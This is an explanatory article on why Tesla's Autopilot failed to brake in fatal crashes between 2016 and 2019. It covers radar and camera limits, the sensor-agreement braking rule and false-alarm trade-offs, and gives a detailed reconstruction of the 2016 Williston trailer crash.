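# Tesla Autopilot's missed obstacles and the fatal crashes of 2016 to 2019

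## What was Autopilot, and which crashes are in question?

Autopilot was a package of driver-assistance functions that Tesla, the American electric car maker, released in October 2015. On a road with clear lane markings, it held a set speed, kept its distance from the vehicle ahead and steered the car within its lane. The driver was supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla stopped including Autopilot in new cars in January 2026 and now sells a more capable subscription, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in its place.

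Investigators, regulators and courts have focused much of their scrutiny of Autopilot on eight fatal crashes, which killed nine people between January 2016 and December 2019. In most of them the car did not brake for something in its path, and in one it steered into a motorway barrier. A ninth crash, in Culver City, California, hurt nobody, but investigators recovered enough data from the car to reconstruct the last seconds before impact in detail.

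Many of the facts come from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes, but it assigns no legal blame and cannot enforce its recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle safety standards, investigates possible defects and can compel a manufacturer to recall its cars.

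### The functions

Tesla sold three functions under the name Autopilot: Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC), Autosteer, and Auto Lane Change, which moved the car into the next lane when the driver signalled. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the report on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, uses the word mainly for TACC and Autosteer running together, which is the combination that matters for the crashes.

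TACC is an adaptive cruise control for which the driver sets a speed and a following distance. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the agency's account of its defect investigation after Williston, TACC used the forward camera and radar to determine whether there was a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The car held the set speed unless there was a slower vehicle ahead, which it followed at a distance measured in seconds. Once the lane cleared, it accelerated back to the set speed. This acceleration recurs in several of the crashes, because TACC speeds the car up when it registers no vehicle ahead, even if something it has not registered is standing in the lane.

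TACC's braking was also limited to 0.5 g, half the acceleration of gravity, according to NTSB. At that rate a car doing 70 mph needs about 100 metres and a little over six seconds to stop, so TACC has to detect a stationary obstacle early to stop the car on its own. A separate alert, the Brake Capacity Warning, warned the driver when the car was closing on a vehicle too fast for TACC's braking to cope. Tesla described TACC in the owner's manual as a comfort feature, "not a collision warning or avoidance system", and told drivers never to depend on it to slow the car adequately.

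Autosteer kept the car in the middle of its lane, using the camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors to locate the lane markings and any vehicle directly ahead. A driver could use TACC alone, but Autosteer required TACC.

Tesla classed both as convenience features. A separate collision avoidance system worked whether or not Autopilot was on, and it had two parts. Forward collision warning (FCW) showed a red vehicle on the instrument panel and sounded a chime when it detected a risk of a frontal collision. The warning lasted until the driver braked or steered away. Drivers could choose an early, medium or late warning, or switch it off. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applied the brakes when it calculated that a frontal collision was unavoidable. It was mainly meant to make the impact less severe, though it could sometimes prevent a collision. AEB turned back on by default each time the driver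 started the car.

A Tesla on Autopilot had two automatic ways to slow for an obstacle. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) braked moderately, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) braked at the last moment. They were not fully independent, because both relied on the same radar and forward camera.

### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

SAE International, which writes engineering standards, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). NHTSA classed a Tesla as Level 1 with only TACC running and as Level 2 once Autosteer was also on. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to act at once. At Level 3 and above, the automated system monitors the road instead.

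The driver has a larger share of the work than it may feel like from behind the wheel. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, on two later crashes of Ford cars, states that the driver's responsibility for monitoring includes detecting hazards. A Level 2 car that runs into a truck has therefore not necessarily malfunctioned. Much of the later argument among investigators and litigants was about whether it was reasonable to give ordinary drivers this responsibility with a product called Autopilot.

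The car measured torque, the slight twisting force that a hand exerts on the steering wheel, to check that the driver was still taking part. If it detected none for long enough, it displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel. A chime followed after 15 seconds and a more insistent one after another 10. If the driver still did nothing, the car began to slow to a stop in its lane 5 seconds later. Touching the wheel cancelled the warnings and restarted the count.

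The delay before the first warning to hold the wheel depended on the software version. In the Williston car, the warning came after one to five minutes at speeds above 45 mph, and at lower speeds it came only if the car was taking a sharp enough curve. Tesla tightened these limits in September 2016. On a divided highway above 45 mph, the warning then came after three minutes if the car was following another vehicle, or two minutes if it was not, and drivers who received repeated warnings temporarily lost the use of Autosteer. Steering-wheel torque is an indirect measure of attention, because it can show that a hand is resting on the wheel but not where the driver is looking.

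Engineers call the roads and conditions for which an automated function was designed its operational design domain. In the manual, Tesla defined Autosteer's domain as highways and limited-access roads, which traffic enters and leaves by ramps and which have no cross traffic. The software did not enforce this limit, and drivers could switch Autosteer on wherever the car could detect lane markings.

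### The sensors up to 2019

Tesla changed the hardware during these years, and the crashes involve more than one generation of it.

Version 1 had a single forward-facing camera for Autopilot, a forward radar, and ultrasonic sensors around the body. The EyeQ3, a chip from the supplier Mobileye, processed the camera's images. A camera records shapes, lane markings and lights, but a computer has to infer what each thing is. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and closing speed of whatever reflects them. Ultrasonic sensors use sound to measure distance over a few metres, so they help with a car in the next lane but not with an obstacle far ahead at highway speed.

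Tesla introduced version 2.0 on all new cars in October 2016, according to the NTSB's report on the Culver City crash, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). It had eight cameras that together covered every direction, and it kept the forward radar and ultrasonic sensors. Version 2.5 followed, and version 3 went into production in early 2019. Both kept the same basic set of sensors.

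The cars that crashed at Culver City, Williston and Handan, China, had version 1. The Williston and Handan crashes happened before version 2.0 existed. The cars at Mountain View, Delray Beach, Key Largo and Cloverdale were newer, and each had a later version that differed from version 1 in what it could detect. A finding about the Williston car therefore can't be applied to the Delray Beach car without further evidence, even though both drove under the side of a trailer.

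Every car in these crashes had both radar and at least one camera facing forward. The Almanac's local reporting on the Mountain View crash describes Autopilot as using radar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors. Tesla did not start leaving radar out of new cars until 2021.

### Three meanings of "blind spot"

People often explain such crashes by saying the car had a blind spot. The phrase covers three different situations, which call for different remedies.

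One kind of blind spot is a gap in coverage, an area that no sensor reaches. This is what drivers usually mean by the term, as with the patch of road their mirrors miss. Version 1 had large gaps because Autopilot used no camera that looked sideways or backwards, and its ultrasonic sensors had a short range. Adding sensors or placing them better closes such a gap.

Occlusion occurs when the sensor covers an area but something blocks its view of an object there. The typical case on a motorway is the cut-out, in which the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a stopped vehicle. NTSB investigators described this as a hard case for driver-assistance systems in general, because the stopped vehicle is in view so briefly. A longer following distance or a lower speed would help, but an extra camera beside the existing one would make little difference.

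A missed detection occurs when an object is in plain view of a working sensor but the system does not register it as something to brake for. At Williston, the weather was clear and a witness saw nothing between the car and the truck, yet NTSB investigators found no record that the system had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The fault in such a case lies in how the system interprets its signals, so adding another sensor of the same kind may well not help. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary of several investigations, lists "considerable limitations in detecting hazards" among the recurring problems of partial automation.

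Occlusion and missed detection can occur within seconds of each other. Once the vehicle ahead has moved out of the way, the obstacle is no longer hidden, so if the car still does not respond, there must be another cause.

### The crashes

The certainty that Autopilot was running varies from crash to crash. The table below marks it as "confirmed" where a US agency established it, as NTSB did for the Williston, Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach crashes. For Mountain View, NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* cites performance data downloaded from the car. For Delray Beach, NTSB announced in its preliminary findings that Autopilot was on (Levin, 2019), before publishing its report, *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

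NHTSA confirmed two more crashes, in Gardena and Cloverdale. *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash involving Autopilot* (Krisher and Dazio, 2022) reports that the Gardena driver faced criminal charges. The Cloverdale driver could not remember whether he had switched Autopilot on.

The evidence for Handan is weaker. Tesla told the press in 2016 that it had "no way of knowing" whether Autopilot was on, because the damaged car could not transmit its logs (Fortune, 2016). In February 2018 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that Tesla had admitted Autopilot was on. CGTN's *Two years on, Tesla admits autopilot mode behind death of Chinese driver* traces the news to a lawyer working on the family's lawsuit, but Yicai Global pointed out that CCTV had not made clear which side the lawyer represented. Tesla reportedly admitted only that Autopilot was on, not that it caused the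 crash, although headlines conflated the two.

In *Umeda et al v. Tesla Inc* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California stated that Autopilot was engaged in the crash on the Tomei Expressway in Japan, and the news article *Tesla Autopilot Crash in Japan* gives the same account. But the court was deciding only whether the family's suit belonged in California or Japan and did not try the facts, so it is safer to treat Autopilot's use as reported rather than established.

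The disputed case is the Key Largo crash, which killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. It led to the jury verdict that the law firm Hanson Bridgett discusses in *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Root reports in *More Self-Driving Controversy Isn't Bad For Tesla. It's Bad For Everyone* that Tesla argued at trial that the driver had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot. The disagreement is thus more about whether Autopilot controlled the car's speed than about whether the driver had switched it on.

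| Date | Place | What the Tesla struck | Deaths | Was Autopilot in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2016 | Handan, Hebei, China | Road sweeper | 1 | Reported by CCTV, quoting a lawyer |
| 7 May 2016 | Williston, Florida | Semitrailer crossing the road | 1 | Confirmed by NTSB |
| 22 January 2018 | Culver City, California | Parked fire truck | 0 | Confirmed by NTSB |
| 23 March 2018 | Mountain View, California | Crash attenuator (impact cushion) in front of a concrete barrier | 1 | Confirmed by NTSB |
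| 29 April 2018 | Tomei Expressway, near Tokyo, Japan | Parked motorcycles and a man standing near them | 1 | Reported in a US court order |
| 1 March 2019 | Delray Beach, Florida | Semitrailer crossing the road | 1 | Confirmed by NTSB |
| 25 April 2019 | Key Largo, Florida | Parked Chevrolet Tahoe | 1 | Disputed: Tesla argued that the driver had overridden it |
| 29 December 2019 | Gardena, California | Honda Civic turning at a junction | 2 | Confirmed by NHTSA |
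| 29 December 2019 | Cloverdale, Indiana | Parked fire truck | 1 | Confirmed by NHTSA |

The table omits some crashes, including one in Fremont, California, in 2019, in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran into the back of a pickup and a 15-year-old passenger in the pickup died. NHTSA did not investigate that crash. Of the nine people who died in the crashes listed, four were driving the Tesla and one was a passenger in it. The other four were in another car or standing by the road, and had not agreed to any warnings about keeping hands on the wheel.

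## How did the car decide whether to brake for an object?

Six things had to happen before a Tesla on Autopilot braked for an object. The camera or radar had to receive light or radio waves from the object (sensing). Software had to pick it out from its surroundings (detection), identify what kind of object it was (classification), follow it over time (tracking) and predict that the car would hit it (threat judgement). The car then had to apply the brakes. The NTSB's Williston report divides such systems more coarsely into sensors, data processing and the mechanisms that work the controls. The middle four steps are all data processing, and a failure at any of them can keep the car from braking for an object in plain view.

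After a crash, it is often impossible to tell which step failed. The Williston car saved camera images only around a collision warning or emergency braking, according to Electronic Design's *NTSB Report Sheds Light on Fatal Crash Involving Tesla Driver Assistance System* (2017), a trade-press summary of the technical findings. It saved eight frames, one second apart, centred on that event. If the car neither warned nor braked, it saved no images of what it had missed. The car also logged the distance to the vehicle ahead, but it recorded 204.6 whenever the system detected no vehicle, so an empty road and an undetected truck produced the same entry. Most of what outsiders know about the individual steps therefore comes from Tesla, its supplier Mobileye and track tests.

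### Sensing

The Williston car had a one-megapixel monochrome camera near the rear-view mirror and a Bosch radar behind the front grille. Electronic Design gives the radar's specified range as 525 feet, or 160 metres, under ideal conditions. At 70 mph a car covers that distance in about five seconds. Since Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) needed about 100 metres to stop from that speed, the software had at most 60 metres, or two seconds, to complete all the other steps. If they took longer, TACC could slow the car but not stop it in time.

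The camera and the radar fail in different conditions. Low sun can blind the camera and dirt can block it, and the Mobileye unit reported both as faults. Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), a company post about a software update, explains that the radar's radio waves pass easily through fog, dust, rain and snow. But wood and painted plastic are also almost transparent to them, and people are partly transparent. Metal reflects the waves like a mirror, which usually makes a vehicle easy to detect, although a flat metal surface at an angle can reflect most of the energy away from the radar.

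Trucks and fire engines are large and mostly metal, so the radar probably received some reflections from them. It was harder to tell those reflections from all the others.

### Detection, and why radar struggles with stationary objects

A radar measures distance by timing the echo. It measures closing speed by the Doppler effect, the same effect that raises the pitch of an approaching siren. If the car and an object are getting closer, the reflected wave comes back at a slightly higher frequency than the one the radar sent out:

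frequency shift = 2 × closing speed ÷ wavelength

*A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300* (Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues, 2017), which reports tests done for NHTSA, gives the Model S radar's frequency as 77 GHz. The wavelength at that frequency is 3.9 millimetres, so when a car travels at 30 metres per second (67 mph) towards a stationary object, the Doppler shift of the radar echo is about 15,400 Hz.

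If a Tesla is travelling at 30 metres per second and the vehicle ahead at 25, the Tesla closes on it at 5 metres per second, which gives a Doppler shift of about 2,600 Hz. Nothing fixed to the ground straight ahead produces that shift, so the moving vehicle stands out clearly. If the vehicle ahead has stopped, the Tesla closes on it at 30 metres per second, almost the same speed at which it closes on the bridge beyond, the sign over the lane and the drain cover in the road. The closing speed of a sign five metres above the radar and 100 metres away is only about four centimetres per second lower than that of a stopped car, far too small a difference to tell them apart in practice.

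A truck crossing at right angles presents almost the same problem. Doppler measures only motion along the line between the radar and an object. The truck may be moving at a fair speed, but hardly any of that motion is towards or away from the Tesla, so its closing speed is again about 30 metres per second. NHTSA (2017) also states in its closing report that the radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla, and that the Williston trailer was not doing so.

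If speed cannot separate a stopped car from a sign, direction might. But a radar's sense of direction is coarse, because the width of its beam depends on the size of the antenna:

beam width in radians ≈ wavelength ÷ antenna width

An antenna width of 8 centimetres is plausible for a unit that has to fit behind a grille, though it is not a published figure for Tesla's radar. Dividing the 3.9-millimetre wavelength by that width gives a beam of 0.049 radians, or about 2.8 degrees. At 100 metres, the beam would be 4.9 metres wide, which is wider than the 12-foot (3.7-metre) lanes at Williston. At the radar's full range of 160 metres, it would be nearly 8 metres wide, more than two lanes.

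The same formula applies to height. An antenna 4 centimetres tall would have a beam almost 10 metres high at a distance of 100 metres, enough to cover both a stopped car and a sign above it.

A radar can locate a single strong reflection more precisely than its beam width suggests, and it can separate two objects in the same beam if their distances or closing speeds differ. It can't easily separate two stationary objects at about the same distance, such as a gantry and a car stopped beneath it, because their closing speeds are also about the same.

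A camera is much better at this. If a one-megapixel image is 1,200 pixels wide and covers 50 degrees (again assumed figures), each pixel spans about 7 centimetres at 100 metres, and the rear of a car is about 25 pixels wide. But a camera doesn't measure distance or speed directly. The two sensors complement each other well if the camera software can identify what is in the image.

Radar also exaggerates some objects. Dish-shaped metal concentrates the reflection, so according to Tesla, a discarded soda can with its concave base towards the car can look like a large and dangerous obstacle. The software therefore could not brake for every strong stationary reflection. It had to discard most of them, and those could include a real stopped vehicle.

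### Classification: what the camera software had learned

A classifier is a program that sorts images into categories. Engineers usually train it by giving it many labelled pictures and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. For a new image, it calculates a score for each category, and the software accepts the object as a vehicle if the score for "vehicle" is high enough. The program has no general concept of a solid thing in the road, so an object that resembles none of the labelled pictures scores low in every category, however large and sharp it is in the image.

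NHTSA found that the EyeQ3, Mobileye's image-processing chip, relied on a large set of images of the rears of vehicles. That was sensible for following traffic, since drivers on a motorway mostly see the backs of other vehicles. But the side of a tractor-trailer was not a "true" target in that dataset, and complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification.

Mobileye's chief communications officer, Dan Galves, said in a statement published in Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* that the automatic emergency braking (AEB) of the time was for rear-end collisions. Mobileye planned for 2018 to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path.

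Tesla answered that its own software did not depend on recognising a vehicle. It said that since January 2016 the car had also braked for "any interruption of the ground plane" in its path, meaning anything that broke up the flat surface of the road, if the radar signature was consistent with an obstacle. NTSB's Williston report describes much the same function. With TACC on, AEB could respond to an object that the camera had detected but could not classify, as long as the radar had detected it too.

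The gap in the training images can't fully explain a missed trailer, because the car had a second way to brake that didn't require the software to know what the object was. But that method also depended on the radar, and Tesla said the Williston trailer's radar signature resembled that of an overhead sign.

Track tests suggest that the second route achieved little with crossing traffic. In the summer of 2016, Forkenbrock and colleagues drove a 2015 Tesla Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 towards a foam dummy car on a remote-controlled platform, built to look realistic to both cameras and radar. Neither car's emergency braking activated in any run in which the dummy crossed its path at a junction or turned left in front of it. The Mercedes had a stereo camera and three radars, while the Tesla had a single camera and a single radar, so extra sensors alone did not solve the problem. The dummy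 was the size of a small car, so these results do not show exactly how the Tesla software would have responded to a trailer.

### Tracking

Tesla wrote that it was hard to tell from a single radar snapshot whether an object was moving, or whether it was there at all, since some reflections are spurious. The radar took a snapshot every tenth of a second, and the software compared several in a row with the car's speed and expected path. At 30 metres per second, the car moves 3 metres between snapshots, so a real stationary object directly ahead should be 3 metres closer each time. A reflection that jumps about or disappears is probably spurious.

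If the software waited for, say, five consistent snapshots, this check would take half a second, during which the car would travel 15 metres. That delay matters much more for an object that has just come into view than for a vehicle the car has been following for a minute. At Culver City, the fire truck came into view only when the vehicle ahead changed lanes.

Crossing vehicles are also in view only briefly. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research group set up by car makers, tested emergency braking against them in a project for NHTSA that ended in 2011. The systems recognised such a target "very late or not at all prior to impact", according to the project report, which NHTSA quotes. Tracking can fail even when the earlier steps work, because the car reaches the object before the software has enough evidence.

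### Judging the threat and applying the brakes

Most objects that a car tracks are not in its way, so the software has to predict where the car will be when it reaches each one. This is hard on a bend. On a curve with a radius of 500 metres, the lane shifts about 10 metres sideways over the next 100 metres. A sign post straight ahead may therefore be well outside the lane, and a stopped car off to one side may be in it.

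A common measure of urgency is the time to collision, which is the distance to an object in the predicted path divided by the closing speed. As that time fell, TACC responded first, then forward collision warning (FCW), then AEB.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) acted so late partly by design. After Model S owners ran a test in which the car sounded a collision warning but did not brake, Tesla told Electrek that AEB did not engage while the driver could still avoid the collision another way, such as by steering.

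A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) needs 46 metres to stop if it brakes at 1 g, about the limit on a dry road, so it must start braking 1.5 seconds before it would reach the obstacle. Moving two metres sideways at half that acceleration takes only 0.9 seconds. If AEB waits until steering can no longer help, it starts braking 27 metres from the obstacle, and the car hits it at 19 metres per second (43 mph). The car has lost more than half its kinetic energy by then, which makes the crash much less severe but still serious.

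Even after detecting an object, the car might not brake for it. Forkenbrock and colleagues tested the Model S behind a dummy car in the same lane, with the dummy's rear facing the Tesla, the view the classifier had learned. In one series, the Tesla approached at 25 mph while the dummy moved at 10 mph. With TACC off, the Tesla warned the driver in all three runs but never applied emergency braking, and it hit the dummy each time at between 2 and 6 mph. Emergency braking did activate in runs with a larger difference in speed. The testers did not try to explain this.

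Another series gave less consistent results. Both vehicles were travelling at 25 mph when the dummy braked, and the testers ran the test four times within 21 minutes, again with TACC off. The Tesla warned and braked hard in two runs, hitting the dummy at less than 5 mph. In another run it warned but did not brake, and hit the dummy at 15.9 mph. In the remaining run it did neither, and hit the dummy at 20 mph. The sun was out and the dummy cast a shadow to one side in the two runs where the Tesla did not brake, while clouds covered the sun in the other two.

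The shadow may have changed the image enough to disrupt the classifier, but there is little evidence for this. In a later series at 35 mph, with TACC and lane-centring on, the dummy cast a shadow in all three runs, and TACC slowed the car properly in two of them. In the third, TACC did not respond when the dummy braked, although FCW and AEB did. Forkenbrock and colleagues could not say why one function failed while two others that used the same sensors worked. The Tesla avoided a collision in most of the rear-end tests, and TACC usually braked enough without AEB. But these runs show that the system could fail to respond to a familiar object even in good weather, and that a warning did not guarantee that the car would brake.

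### The agreement rule

Sensor fusion combines the output of several kinds of sensor into one judgement about the surroundings. Tesla's automatic emergency braking required both the camera and the radar to register an object before it would act, NHTSA reported in 2017. NTSB's Culver City report gave the same description, citing Tesla. Neither agency states whether the gentler braking of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control required the same agreement.

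Whether two sensors are safer than one depends on how the software combines them. Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor misses 10% of real obstacles and wrongly flags 1% of harmless objects, and that their errors are independent.

If each sensor independently detects 90% of real obstacles, a car that brakes only when both sensors agree responds to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of them. It misses 19%, nearly twice as many as either sensor would miss alone. If the car brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

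The result is reversed for false alarms. Both sensors flag the same harmless object 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01), while at least one flags it about 2% of the time. The last column of the table assumes that the car passes 1,000 harmless stationary objects an hour.

| Rule for braking | Real obstacles missed | Harmless objects flagged | False brakings in 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor decides alone | 10% | 1% | 50,000 |
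| Both sensors must agree | 19% | 0.01% | 500 |
| Either sensor is enough | 1% | About 2% | About 100,000 |

*All figures are illustrative and none is a measurement of a Tesla.*

The assumption of independent errors favors sensor fusion, because an object that is difficult for one sensor may also be difficult for the other. If the camera and the radar always missed the same obstacles, both rules would miss 10%, and the second sensor would add nothing.

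A sensor can also miss some kinds of object far more often than it does on average. Suppose that the camera software fails to register 95% of trailer sides, while the radar still misses only 10%. Under the agreement rule, the car then misses 95.5% of them. Even a perfect radar would reduce that only to 95%, because both sensors must register the trailer. For the same reason, the car misses a stopped vehicle that the camera has recognised if the radar software discards it.

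### Why false alarms dominated the design

A designer might choose a rule that misses 19% of obstacles over one that misses 1% because a car meets real stationary obstacles far less often than harmless objects. A thousand harmless objects an hour means one about every 108 metres at 67 mph, which is plausible on a road with signs, bridges, barriers and litter. Over 5,000 hours, or nearly 14 years of driving an hour a day, the car passes five million of them and might meet one stopped vehicle in its lane that the driver has not already dealt with.

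Even the strict rule, with an error rate of 0.01%, would then cause 500 false emergency brakings for that one real obstacle. Only about one braking in 600 would be justified. If the car braked whenever either sensor reported an obstacle, it would brake falsely every three minutes, and no one would drive it. To reduce false brakings to one in 5,000 hours, the software could misjudge only about one harmless object in five million.

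NHTSA's investigation covered 43,781 Teslas. If each drove for an hour a day, the strict rule's error rate would produce about 4,400 false emergency stops every day, some with another vehicle close behind.

Tesla gave false alarms as its reason for caution. Its post called them "the big problem" in using radar to stop the car, because needless braking would at best annoy people and at worst injure them. Tech.co's *Elon Musk on Tesla's Autopilot 8.0* quotes Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, as saying of the earlier software that "we weren't confident that we could resolve false positives". NHTSA noted that the algorithms in both the Tesla and comparable cars aimed to avoid false braking. The 2011 project for the agency had listed the risk of more false activations as one reason braking for crossing traffic was unlikely to reach the market soon.

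In September 2016 Tesla announced a way around the dilemma. The radar would be able to trigger braking without confirmation from the camera, which *Tesla Shifting Autopilot from Camera to Radar-Based Sensing* (Morris, 2016) reported as a change of main sensor. To limit false alarms, the company planned to have its customers' cars record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects that the radar detected. If several cars drove safely past an object, Tesla would add it to a whitelist of harmless objects at known locations.

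A whitelist reduces the number of harmless objects the software has to classify, so it can reduce false braking even if the error rate stays the same. If it covered 99% of those objects, the 500 false brakings in the illustration would fall to 5. The car should still be able to respond to a fire truck that parked in the lane ten minutes ago, because the truck would not be on the list. The method is less reliable when a vehicle stops close to a listed sign or bridge, because a radar with a wide beam may not distinguish the two.

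Tesla planned to start with mild braking and increase it to full strength only when the system was about 99.99% certain of a collision. At that certainty, only about one full braking in 10,000 would be a mistake. This is a much stricter standard than the illustrative error rate of 0.01% per harmless object, at which nearly all full brakings would be mistakes.

This plan may have changed little about what the cars did. Tesla would let them brake on radar alone only if data showed that false alarms would be rare, and the announcement does not establish that this condition was ever met. The car that crashed in Culver City in January 2018 was running software installed the previous month, more than a year after the announcement, yet Tesla told NTSB that AEB required the radar and the camera to agree.

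It is arguably reasonable to accept more misses in a car with a driver, because an attentive driver can brake for an obstacle the car misses but can do little about an emergency stop the car has already begun in front of a following truck. This argument depends on the driver watching the road. It is weakest for a rare obstacle that appears after months in which TACC has handled ordinary traffic well, because the driver then has little reason to expect a miss.

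## Why did Autopilot drive under crossing trailers in 2016 and 2019?

Joshua Brown died near Williston, Florida, in 2016, and Jeremy Banner died in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, each when his Tesla, running on Autopilot, drove under the side of a trailer crossing the highway. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations*, a web page that lists the agency's cases, describes the second crash as one that "closely resembles" the first. But the cars had different cameras and software, and the light was very different, so a detail present in only one crash cannot explain both.

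### Williston, 7 May 2016

Brown, 40, was driving a 2015 Model S east from a job in Cedar Key. Autopilot ran for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. At 4:34:21 p.m. he raised the cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. According to the NTSB, the car recorded no input from him and no change in steering angle in the 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but none in the last 95 seconds, or about three kilometres.

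The truck came from the opposite direction, pulling a 53-foot refrigerated trailer of farm produce, and turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. A man driving some way behind the truck saw the Tesla come over a rise before the truck began to turn, and thought the car would have to slow down. Then the trailer blocked his view, and he heard the crash.

The truck driver gave investigators two accounts, according to *Special Crash Investigations Program* (Herrera, 2018), a presentation of the regulator's own inquiry. He first said he had not seen the Tesla. In a second interview, he said he had come to a full stop, seen no vehicles and begun to turn, then noticed the Tesla coming over the rise while he was accelerating. He thought he had time to finish the turn. The Florida Highway Patrol cited him for failing to yield. His blood contained THC, the active ingredient of cannabis,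 but the NTSB could not determine whether it had impaired him.

The height of the trailer made the crash much worse. Its lower edge passed just above the car's bonnet and below the tops of the headrests, so the front of the car, which is built to absorb a collision, hit almost nothing, and the windscreen pillars and roof took the impact. The car lost so little speed that its airbags did not deploy until it hit a utility pole 8.4 seconds later, after running off the road and through two fences. NTSB doubted that guards along the side of the trailer would have changed the outcome much, because researchers typically test such guards at 35 mph, less than half the Tesla's speed.

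Forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) were both switched on, as far as the recorded data show. Neither activated.

### How much time was there?

The road was straight, but the rise to the west limited how far ahead Brown could see. NTSB used the highway's profile to calculate a sight distance of 1,132 feet, which the Tesla would cover in 10.4 seconds. The recorded data fit that figure fairly well. The load on the motor began to decrease about 9.7 seconds before the impact, as it would when the car started down the slope.

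Herrera's team measured the viewing distances by parking a similar truck at the junction and approaching it at a Tesla driver's eye height. The table converts these distances into seconds at 74 mph and also lists the car's stopping distances.

| Point on the approach | Distance | Time at 74 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the truck comes into view (Herrera) | 1,417 ft (432 m) | 13.1 s |
| Calculated sight distance (NTSB) | 1,132 ft (345 m) | 10.4 s |
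| Whole truck in view (Herrera) | 961 ft (293 m) | 8.9 s |
| Last point to stop at 0.5 g, the limit of TACC's braking | 366 ft (112 m) | 3.4 s |
| Last point to stop at 0.8 g, hard braking on a dry road | 229 ft (70 m) | 2.1 s |

A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed to notice the danger 3.6 seconds before the impact. By NTSB's figure, Brown could have looked away for more than six seconds after the truck came into view and still stopped. Herrera more cautiously estimated that Brown had seven seconds or slightly more to act. By contrast, the driver and the car had less than three seconds in most of the other Autopilot crashes NHTSA reviewed.

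The car itself had much less time to react, because the truck was in its lane for only part of the ten seconds it was visible. The Tesla hit the trailer about 45 feet behind the front of the truck, so the truck had traveled about 45 feet since it started to cross the car's path. Its speed is unknown because someone moved the truck the next day and the engine computer lost its data for the crash. At 10 mph, the truck would have covered that distance in 3.1 seconds.

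A person can see a truck starting to turn and lift off the accelerator before the truck blocks the lane. But software that responds only to objects already in the lane would have had about three seconds to stop the car, slightly less than Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (TACC) needed even if it braked immediately.

### The white trailer and the bright sky

When the crash became public, Tesla said in a statement reproduced by Traffic Technology Today that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky". The company also mentioned the trailer's high ride height and its position across the road.

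The evidence suggests that the sun did not dazzle the camera or the driver. The car was heading east in the late afternoon, so NTSB placed the sun high in the sky and behind it. The witness, who was driving west with the sun in front of him, reported no problem with glare.

It could also mean that the trailer and the sky were about equally bright, so the trailer did not stand out. The sun's position slightly supports this reading, because the sun was shining on the side of the trailer that faced the Tesla. The car's camera was monochrome, so it could not have used the difference between white and blue to tell the trailer from the sky.

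The slope of the road makes even this version doubtful. The Tesla was coming down a gradient of about 2.15%, so 100 metres away it was about two metres higher than the junction where the truck was crossing. A camera 1.3 metres above the road would then have been level with a point about 3.4 metres up the trailer. Trailers of this type are usually about 4.1 metres tall, so on this rough calculation only the top of the trailer stood against the sky, with land behind the rest. At 50 metres, a little over half of the trailer's side would have been against the sky, unless there were trees behind it.

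The camera's images would have settled the question, but the car saved no images of the crash because it neither warned the driver nor braked. Investigators recovered some images from its memory card, but these came from an earlier, unrelated event.

Tesla soon gave Electrek a fuller explanation. It said the brakes had not activated because of the "high, white side of the box truck" combined with a radar signature very similar to that of an overhead sign.

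The second statement is more plausible because it fits what is known about the design. AEB required the camera and the radar to agree, so a failure of either was enough to prevent braking. But the recorded data cannot confirm it. They contain no sign that the car detected any object at or just before the crash, and that would be the case whether the camera failed to pick out the trailer or the radar software discarded it.

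The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the control system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system had not recognised this one. This conclusion did not depend on the trailer's colour. If that is right, the system might also have missed a dark trailer.

The car did, however, have a function that might have braked for the trailer. With TACC on, AEB could also respond to objects that the camera software could not classify. NHTSA's report notes that the system was then also supposed to avoid stationary objects in the car's path, and a crossing truck registers as almost stationary on the radar. Tesla had not designed the system for crossing traffic, but that does not explain why this function failed to respond.

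No one knows whether the camera software ever separated the trailer from its background, whether the radar received a strong reflection that the software then discarded, or whether a trailer of another colour would have changed the outcome.

It is also unclear why Brown did not react. Tesla said he did not notice the trailer against the sky, but this is a guess, since he died in the crash. The NTSB concluded that he was not paying attention to the road but could not determine why. It found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or other drugs. Investigators found laptops and a phone among his belongings but no evidence that he was using any of them, although damage left the results for the phone and one laptop inconclusive. A computer mount was attached to the front passenger seat, but its joints were all loose after the crash, and Herrera's team could not tell how it had been positioned.

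### Could other cars brake for crossing traffic?

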